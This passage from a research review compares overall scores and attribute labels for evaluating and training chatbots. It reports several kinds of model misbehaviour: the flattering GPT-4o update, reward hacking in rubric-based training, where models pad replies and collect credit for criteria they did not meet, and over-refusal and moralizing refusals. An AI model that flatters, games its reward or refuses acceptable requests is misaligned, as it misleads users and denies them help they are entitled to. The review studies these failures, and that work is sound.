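The broadest comparison within the attribute row comes from Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*. Students held 400 conversations with four chatbots, averaging about 30 turns each. Other people then labeled them using four methods:

- **Whole-conversation ratings.** Raters scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including emotional understanding, consistency and overall quality.
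- **Single-reply ratings.** Raters scored every reply by the chatbot on the same eight qualities.
- **Comparisons.** Raters read two conversations and said which was better on each of the eight qualities.
- **Behavior labels.** Raters marked whether each reply showed any of 16 behaviors, such as contradicting itself, ignoring the user or responding inappropriately to the user's emotions. The researchers call this method ABC-Eval.

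A second person labeled 100 of the conversations. Agreement was higher for most behavior labels than for most ratings and comparisons. This fits the idea that people agree more when they can point to something in the text.

The behavior labels also explained overall quality better. The student in each conversation judged its overall quality and someone else labeled the behaviors, so one rater's general impression couldn't have created the relationship by influencing both. Inappropriate responses to emotions, irrelevance, self-contradiction and repetition were all closely related to overall quality. Comparisons on separate attributes predicted it worst.

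This study's closest measures of interaction quality are its labels for emotional behavior, and they did well. The researchers tested how many of the six pairs of chatbots they could tell apart with each label, using 32 conversations per bot. At the usual 5% significance level, the yes/no label for inappropriate emotional responses separated five pairs. Whole-conversation ratings of emotional understanding separated three, single-reply ratings one, and comparisons none. Condescension and preachiness are also specific behaviors, so yes/no labels might suit them too.

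These results favor specific, observable attributes, but several things besides the yes/no format could explain them. The raters who used behavior labels first practiced on three example conversations per task, received corrections, and had to do well on the last one. There were also 16 behaviors and only seven narrower qualities on the other forms, so the behavior labels may have covered more of what people care about. Rare behaviors were also hard to assess: the chatbots hardly ever insulted anyone, so the agreement figure for antisocial replies was very uncertain. Preachiness would be hard to assess for the same reason in conversations where few replies lecture.

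Finch and colleagues found that raters agreed more when choosing the better of two conversations overall than when rating each one's overall quality. They say that whole-conversation ratings may be the most robust and cheapest way to measure overall quality. They recommend adding behavior labels to find specific weaknesses, but they don't recommend dropping the overall question.

Newer evidence from education suggests that people don't always agree more on attributes than on an overall score. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), people who graded students' answers to economics and medical tasks often agreed more on a summary score than on individual criteria, although agreement on the summary was still below 0.80. If a summary adds up several criteria, some of this difference is expected because errors on the criteria partly cancel, so the total can be useful even when agreement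 on each attribute is low.

The results probably differ because the studies rated different kinds of attributes. Checking whether a chatbot repeated itself takes less interpretation than deciding how well a student met a criterion in economics. The label "defines a term the user already knows" is more like the repetition check, and "is condescending" is more like the economics criterion.

### What the labels cost

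Finch and colleagues paid raters about $20 an hour. Their median times per conversation give a rough cost for each method (the time for behavior labels covers a final, shorter set of behaviors):

| Method | Minutes per conversation | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-conversation ratings | 2.8 | $0.93 |
| Comparisons | 4.4 | $1.47 |
| Behavior labels | 15.2 | $5.07 |
| Single-reply ratings | 19.9 | $6.63 |

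Most of the extra time comes from labeling every reply rather than from asking about several attributes. Rating a whole conversation on eight qualities took less than three minutes. Labeling the behaviors in each reply took more than five times as long, but it also shows where in the conversation a fault occurs.

A developer could instead spend that time on more raters. Suppose one person's whole-conversation rating has a reliability of 0.3, where 1 would mean no random error. This number is made up. A standard formula gives the reliability of the average of k people's ratings:

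$$\frac{k \times 0.3}{1 + (k - 1) \times 0.3}$$

With five raters, the reliability is 0.68, so five quick ratings could be more reliable than one set of careful labels that takes slightly longer. However, averaging wouldn't remove a bias that all five raters share, such as trust in a confident tone.

Smith and colleagues also recorded how long each method took to compare two chatbots on all three questions. Comparing the bots at every turn took about 17 hours of work, and comparing whole conversations took about 18. Judging each bot separately took about 9 hours, partly because raters answered all three questions in one session. The number of ratings differed between methods, so these totals don't show which one gives the most information per hour.

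Comparing replies with LLM judges becomes expensive when a prompt has many replies. Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for 24,600 scores and $600 for 46,500 comparisons, each run in both orders. At those prices, scoring five replies to a prompt costs about 3 cents, while comparing all ten pairs costs about 13 cents. Adding attributes multiplies either cost if the judge answers each question in a separate call, as it should to limit halo effects. For human raters, adding attributes may increase the time less steeply because they read each reply only once. In the image study by Collins and colleagues, eight attribute questions took 3.5 times as long as the overall question.

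### What each comparison can tell us about decomposition

None of the studies in this table had a separate label for preachiness, condescension or over-caution. Their results apply to interaction quality only if those faults behave like the attributes the researchers measured.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What it shows about decomposition | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2-Preference | One absolute overall score, the same score plus four attributes, or pairwise overall choices | Adding four attributes to an overall score made little difference on RewardBench | Whether narrow attributes can replace an overall score, or whether scores for tone would help |
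| Bansal and colleagues | Absolute or pairwise, with an overall question | Nothing directly, but an evaluation can favor the format used in training | Whether attribute scores would conflict with overall choices more often |
| *Pairwise or Pointwise?* | Absolute or pairwise, with the same question | Comparing can magnify differences in style, even when the judge has only one attribute to assess | Whether people do the same |
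| He and colleagues | Six ways of asking an LLM judge for an overall score | Detailed criteria can make an overall score less useful for training | Whether a separate score for each criterion would work better |
| Smith and colleagues | Absolute or pairwise, single replies or whole conversations, and three questions | People gave similar answers about preference and humanness when asked only one of them | Whether this was a halo effect or a real connection |
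| Finch and colleagues | Absolute, pairwise and yes/no labels for attributes | Specific behavior labels can explain overall quality better than broad attribute ratings | How much was due to training, the number of labels or the yes/no format |
| *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* | Individual criteria or a summary score | People can agree on a total while disagreeing about its parts | Whether this also happens with AI replies |
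| Yang and colleagues | Pairwise overall choices or absolute rubric scores | Overall choices recovered the intended ranking of legal work much better than rubrics did | Whether the overall question or the comparison made the difference |

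## What each kind of label does in training

A label can describe replies accurately and still be a poor target for training. A reward model only approximates what people want, and training favors replies that score well, including those scored highly by mistake. Past a certain point, the score keeps rising while the replies get worse, a problem called over-optimization. *RubricArmor* (2026), a paper on writing better rubrics, credits this finding to Gao and colleagues, who in 2023 checked replies against a separate "gold" reward model that stood in for the truth.

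For example, a reward model might learn that raters tend to prefer replies that open with sympathy. After a little training, the assistant would learn to acknowledge the grounded teenager's frustration, but after a lot, it might begin every answer with a paragraph of sympathy.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

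OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company calls this an early assessment and doesn't report retraining the model without the thumbs data, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

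Before the release, OpenAI had this evidence:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, including tests of chat and personality | Generally good |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some said that the model "felt" slightly off |
| A release test for sycophancy | OpenAI didn't have one |

OpenAI trusted the users over the testers and released the update, which it now describes as the wrong call.

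People who favor attribute scores can say that this is what happens when a developer trains on overall approval. Users liked the flattery, as they did in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, so they rated it highly. A single score for sycophancy would probably have caught the problem. OpenAI's Model Spec already told models not to be sycophantic, but the release process didn't measure sycophancy.

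People who favor overall judgments can point out that OpenAI had many separate tests, and the results looked good. The only warning came from people who talked to the model and formed a general impression. They couldn't name the fault precisely, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Those who favor overall judgments expect people to notice a quality this way when nobody has thought to measure it.

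Both readings seem right, but about different stages. Attribute scores are useful once the developer knows what to look for, and an overall impression can show that the list of attributes is missing something. The episode is weaker evidence about pairwise preferences, because a thumbs-up is an overall rating of one reply and comes from the person the reply flatters. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's first explanation, that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Attribute scores from the same users might not have helped, as with the participants in the flattery experiments.

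OpenAI's remedies draw on both readings. The company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and would block a release over qualitative concerns about behavior even if the A/B tests looked good.

### A reward model with fourteen weights

Some researchers hope that a reward model built from a few named attributes will leave less room for over-optimization. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, had a language model score replies from 1 to 10 on thirteen features, such as factuality, readability and repetitiveness. They added the reply's length as a fourteenth feature, then used logistic regression on pairwise preferences to fit a weight for each feature.

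An ordinary reward model would have learned from the same overall preferences, so the experiment tests whether decomposing the reward model helps rather than whether asking raters about attributes does.

To measure over-optimization, the researchers used an existing reward model as the gold standard and had it label pairs of replies. They trained each type of reward model on those labels. They then generated up to 256 replies to a prompt and picked the one that the new reward model scored highest. That score always rises as the number of replies grows. If the gold-standard model's score for the picked reply rises with it, the rank correlation between the two scores is close to 1.

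In another test, they used reward models trained on the original preferences to pick the best of 16 replies, then had Claude 2 compare it with a random one from the same 16. The table gives both results for HH-RLHF and for SHP, a dataset of replies to forum posts.

| Reward model | Rank correlation with gold: HH-RLHF | SHP | Best-of-16 win rate: HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourteen features, scored by GPT-3.5 | 0.997 | 0.981 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
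| Fourteen features, scored by Flan-T5-XL | 0.926 | 0.928 | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Ordinary, built on Flan-T5-XL | 0.665 | 0.057 | 58.8% | 56.4% |

The bottom two rows are the fairest comparison, because both reward models use the same language model. On SHP, the ordinary reward model's score was almost useless as a guide to the gold score once selection became intense. The decomposed one held up much better, probably because fourteen weights can't fit the quirks of a dataset as closely as three billion parameters can. (The researchers tested the GPT-3.5 version with at most 16 replies per prompt, which is a milder test.)

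The win rates are less one-sided. The two Flan-T5 models are effectively tied on SHP, where the standard errors are about four points. An ordinary reward model trained on more data won 82.9% of the time on HH-RLHF, slightly more than the best decomposed model. A developer with plenty of preference data may therefore gain little from decomposition.

The fitted weights are also hard to interpret. Readability had a weight of +0.18 when GPT-3.5 scored the features and −0.12 when Flan-T5 did. Taking the user's individual preferences into account had a small negative weight with both models. People presumably don't dislike replies that suit them, so it's more likely that the features overlap and the regression splits the weight among them somewhat arbitrarily.

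No feature covers preachiness or condescension, and many of the replies were too short to have a tone. For example, when asked what people can create with Java, one model answered "Robots". The results are mainly about relevance, detail and correctness.

### Three rewards that compete

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked workers to read long answers to factual questions and mark any passage that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, any incorrect or unverifiable fact, and any missing information. The same group of workers also compared pairs of answers overall. Each task took about six minutes per question.

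The researchers trained one reward model for each type of error and one on the overall preferences. They then trained one version of a small language model with the error reward models and another with the preference reward model. In a human evaluation of 200 questions, the version trained on the three error types made fewer errors of fact and relevance. Raters found its answers more complete than the other version's in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. The version trained on preferences made fewer factual errors than before training, but its answers became less relevant and more repetitive.

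When raters compared the two versions overall, they preferred the one trained on error types on 61 questions (30.5%) and the one trained on overall preferences on 49 (24.5%), with ties on the rest. This difference could easily be chance. Still, training on attribute labels did at least as well as training on overall preferences, which one might expect to have the advantage in an overall comparison.

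The two versions also differed in where the reward applied. The preference model gave one score at the end of each answer, while two of the three error models scored each sentence or part of a sentence. This difference may explain some of the improvement. In a separate experiment on toxic text, the researchers used the same attribute and scoring tool but scored after each sentence instead of once at the end. Average worst-case toxicity fell from 0.130 to 0.081. A developer could likewise mark the sentence where a lecture begins, which isn't possible with an overall preference.

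When the researchers removed one of the three rewards, the answers got worse on the quality it had rewarded. Without the reward for relevance, the average answer grew from 102 to 179 tokens as the model copied long passages from its sources. Without the reward for factual accuracy, the model answered directly but made things up. The experiment didn't measure tone, but the same could happen with an attribute such as preachiness. If moral commentary makes an answer look more complete, a developer who rewards completeness without scoring preachiness may get preachier answers.

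### Scoring refusals for judgmental language

OpenAI has tested attribute rewards on a fault very close to preachiness. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) broke the company's policy on refusals into yes/no statements about a reply. One is that the reply contains judgmental language criticizing the user's request or values, such as "That request is reprehensible." Others are that it apologizes briefly, refuses, or complies.

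A language model estimates the probability φ that each statement is true of a reply. The total reward adds these probabilities, with weights, to the score from an ordinary reward model trained on preferences for helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

The weights come from the written policy rather than from raters' choices. The researchers generated four replies to each prompt, including an ideal one and some with deliberate faults, then adjusted the weights until the total reward ranked the replies as the policy required. They needed only 518 replies with human labels, which they used to refine the questions they put to the language model.

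For comparison, they trained another model on human safety data. Experienced annotators gave each reply an overall score from 1 to 7 under detailed guidelines. Researchers who didn't know which model had written which reply then judged the results:

| Reward used in training | Replies without unsafe content | Acceptable requests not refused | F1 score (balance of the two) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness preferences only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
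| Helpfulness preferences plus human safety scores | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness preferences plus rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rules cut refusals of acceptable requests from about 15% to 3% but led to some unsafe replies. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad the unsafe replies are, since the F1 score gives both kinds of failure equal weight.

For tone, however, the model trained on human scores did better than the one trained with rules. In tests on smaller models, the researchers counted how often a request that called for a refusal got one in the ideal style, with no judgmental language or other faults. The rate was 93.8% for the model trained on human scores and 76.7% for the model trained with rules. The researchers measured style with the rules' own yes/no statements, which should have favored the model trained on them. Part of the gap may reflect a difference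 in caution, because a model that wrongly complied also failed the test. But the result doesn't support the idea that separate rules are better at removing judgmental language.

The human scores, though, followed a written policy. Annotators were to give a perfect refusal a 7, mark down refusals with faults such as excessive length, and give disallowed content a 1, so they were combining several attributes into one score. For a developer who cares about tone, that may be a good compromise between a free overall preference and separate attribute ratings.

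The first model trained on the human data refused every acceptable request in the evaluation set. The annotators had followed their instructions, but only a third of the data for acceptable requests included a refusal as a bad example, so good refusals appeared three times as often as bad ones in the reward model's training data. The researchers fixed this by adding refusals to the data by hand. A rule against refusing acceptable requests avoids this problem because it penalizes a bad refusal whenever one appears in training.

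*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) also adds an attribute reward to an overall one. For replies to harmless prompts, it averages a preference-trained reward model's score with an LLM judge's verdict on whether the reply is a refusal. On the paper's five-point scale for the severity of refusals, a reply gets a 5, the worst score, if it "moralizes/scolds" or if it refuses even safe, related requests. A developer who saw only the 5 wouldn't know whether the model had lectured the user or refused too broadly.

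### Checklists that reward adding more

Since 2025, many researchers have trained models on rubrics written for each request. An early method, from *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), extracts a checklist from the user's instructions, and AI judges and small programs check the reply against it. It was the only method tested that improved a 7-billion-parameter model on all five benchmarks, with gains of 3 to 6 points on three of them. These benchmarks mostly test whether a reply does what the user asked, which suits a checklist well because the user has already supplied most of the criteria.

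Later studies found that a model can satisfy a rubric while its replies get worse. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and scientific questions, then had three leading language models judge the replies from before and after training. For the medical model trained with the more accurate judge, the three judges preferred the replies from after training on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without it, they preferred the replies from before training on 78.4%.

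On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics themselves are partly to blame, because 90.2% of their weight was on criteria that a reply could meet by containing something, and only 8.6% was on criteria that required the judge to verify a claim or check that something was absent.

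That imbalance would be a serious problem for interaction quality. A good reply leaves out preachiness, condescension and over-caution, so they belong in the neglected 8.6%. Some rubrics even reward disclaimers, which gives a model an incentive to add the same warning to every reply. The effect on over-caution is a guess, because Mahmoud and colleagues didn't measure tone or retrain with more balanced rubrics.

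As training with a weaker judge went on, the medical model increasingly earned credit for criteria it hadn't met. All three reference judges rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria at the start and 65% by the end. With a more accurate judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was accepting a reply that met only one part of a criterion with several parts. A developer should therefore split a criterion such as "does not lecture or talk down to the user" into two.

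*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries to prevent this kind of exploitation by randomly leaving out some criteria at each training step, so that the model can't rely on any one of them. It detects exploitation by comparing the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge from a different model family. But if no criterion mentions condescension, dropping criteria won't add one, and a stronger judge using the same rubric won't penalize condescension either.

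### The same criteria, added up differently

The weighted sum may be part of the problem. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that a sum lets a model make up for missing the one thing that matters by collecting points for unimportant things. In one example, a user writes "My baby has a fever." The trained model replies with more than 10,000 characters and fails both criteria that physicians wrote for the case, one of which is not to bury the referral in verbose text.

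The researchers kept the medical criteria the same and changed only how the judge turned them into a reward. They then measured coverage, which is how much of a detailed rubric a reply satisfies, and appropriateness, which is how well it meets physicians' criteria that the model never trained on:

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
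| Weighted sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Criteria in groups, with credit only if the whole group is met | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score, given after reading the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

The judge had the same list in every case, so this is close to a clean test of whether the scores should be separate. One overall score beat the sum on both measures. It recovered about 38% of the lost appropriateness, but the model still ended well below where it started. Limiting the length of replies recovered almost nothing (27.1), so verbosity alone doesn't explain the loss.

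The grouping rule matters for tone because it makes the credit for one attribute depend on whether the reply meets others. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and a reply meets all of them except "does not lecture the user". Under a simple sum, the reply scores 90%. If the developer groups that criterion with four others, the reply loses the credit for all five and scores 50%, so the model can't make up for a lecture by adding one more useful fact.

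With the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The researchers don't know why writing improved. The medical criteria cover some aspects of communication, such as making an emergency referral clear, but mostly concern whether the reply gives the right advice.

#### Simple instructions for AI annotators

The *AIR* experiments by He and colleagues also support using a single score and a simple prompt. The LLM judge's scores were most useful for training when it rated one reply at a time without detailed guidelines.

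Averaging five scores from the judge didn't help either, and did 1.9 points worse than using a single score. Choosing better pairs of replies for training added 2.5 points, while improving the annotation added 1.8, so a developer with limited time might do better to work on the replies than on the rating form. The benchmarks cover chat, reasoning, coding and math, but don't measure tone separately.

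The harm from detailed guidelines in *AIR* doesn't necessarily contradict the medical study, where the judge did well with a long checklist. The medical checklists were specific to each request, while a language model wrote the *AIR* guidelines for whole types of task. The medical study also didn't test the judge giving an overall score without a checklist, so we can't tell from it whether the checklist helped.

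### Rubrics and preferences together

The rubric study most relevant to tone is *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, October 2026). The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter chat model on rubrics and sorted the criteria into five groups: following instructions, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. The total score kept rising during training, but the communication style score stagnated. Within that group, conciseness scores fell steadily because the model was padding its replies with redundant points to satisfy more criteria.

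Communication style had less weight than the groups that improved, so the model could neglect it cheaply. Xia and colleagues dealt with this by standardizing the scores within each group and then giving every group equal weight. They also tried a reward model trained on overall preferences, alone and in combination with the rubrics. These are average scores on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, late in training:

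| Reward used in training | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 61.8 |
| Rubric total | 67.4 |
| Rubric groups, standardized and equally weighted | 72.5 |
| Overall preference | 77.1 |
| Rubric total plus overall preference | 78.1 |
| Rubric groups plus the part of overall preference that they don't predict | 79.6 |

As a single reward, overall preference worked much better, and adding the rubrics improved the result slightly. The benchmark may partly explain this, because it also relies on an LLM judge's overall verdicts, and an evaluation can favor the format used in training, as in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. The result doesn't contradict the checklist study from 2025, which used different rubrics, reward models and starting models. "Communication style" here mostly means readability and conciseness, so a condescending reply could still score well.

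The method in the last row tries to extract from overall preferences whatever the rubric has missed. It predicts the preference score from the rubric scores, subtracts the prediction, and rescales what is left:

$$\text{remainder} = \frac{\text{preference score} - \text{prediction from rubric scores}}{\text{standard deviation of the difference}}$$

The remainder then counts as much as any other group. If raters dislike being lectured, this would penalize lectures even if the rubric doesn't mention them.

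But the remainder would also contain things that raters like but shouldn't, such as flattery, and rescaling gives them more weight. If the rubric scores explained 90% of the variation in the preference score, the method would multiply the remainder by about three. A rubric criterion against flattery would penalize it directly, and the subtraction would then remove much of its effect on the preference score. Xia and colleagues didn't test for flattery, so a developer using this method would need to check for it separately.
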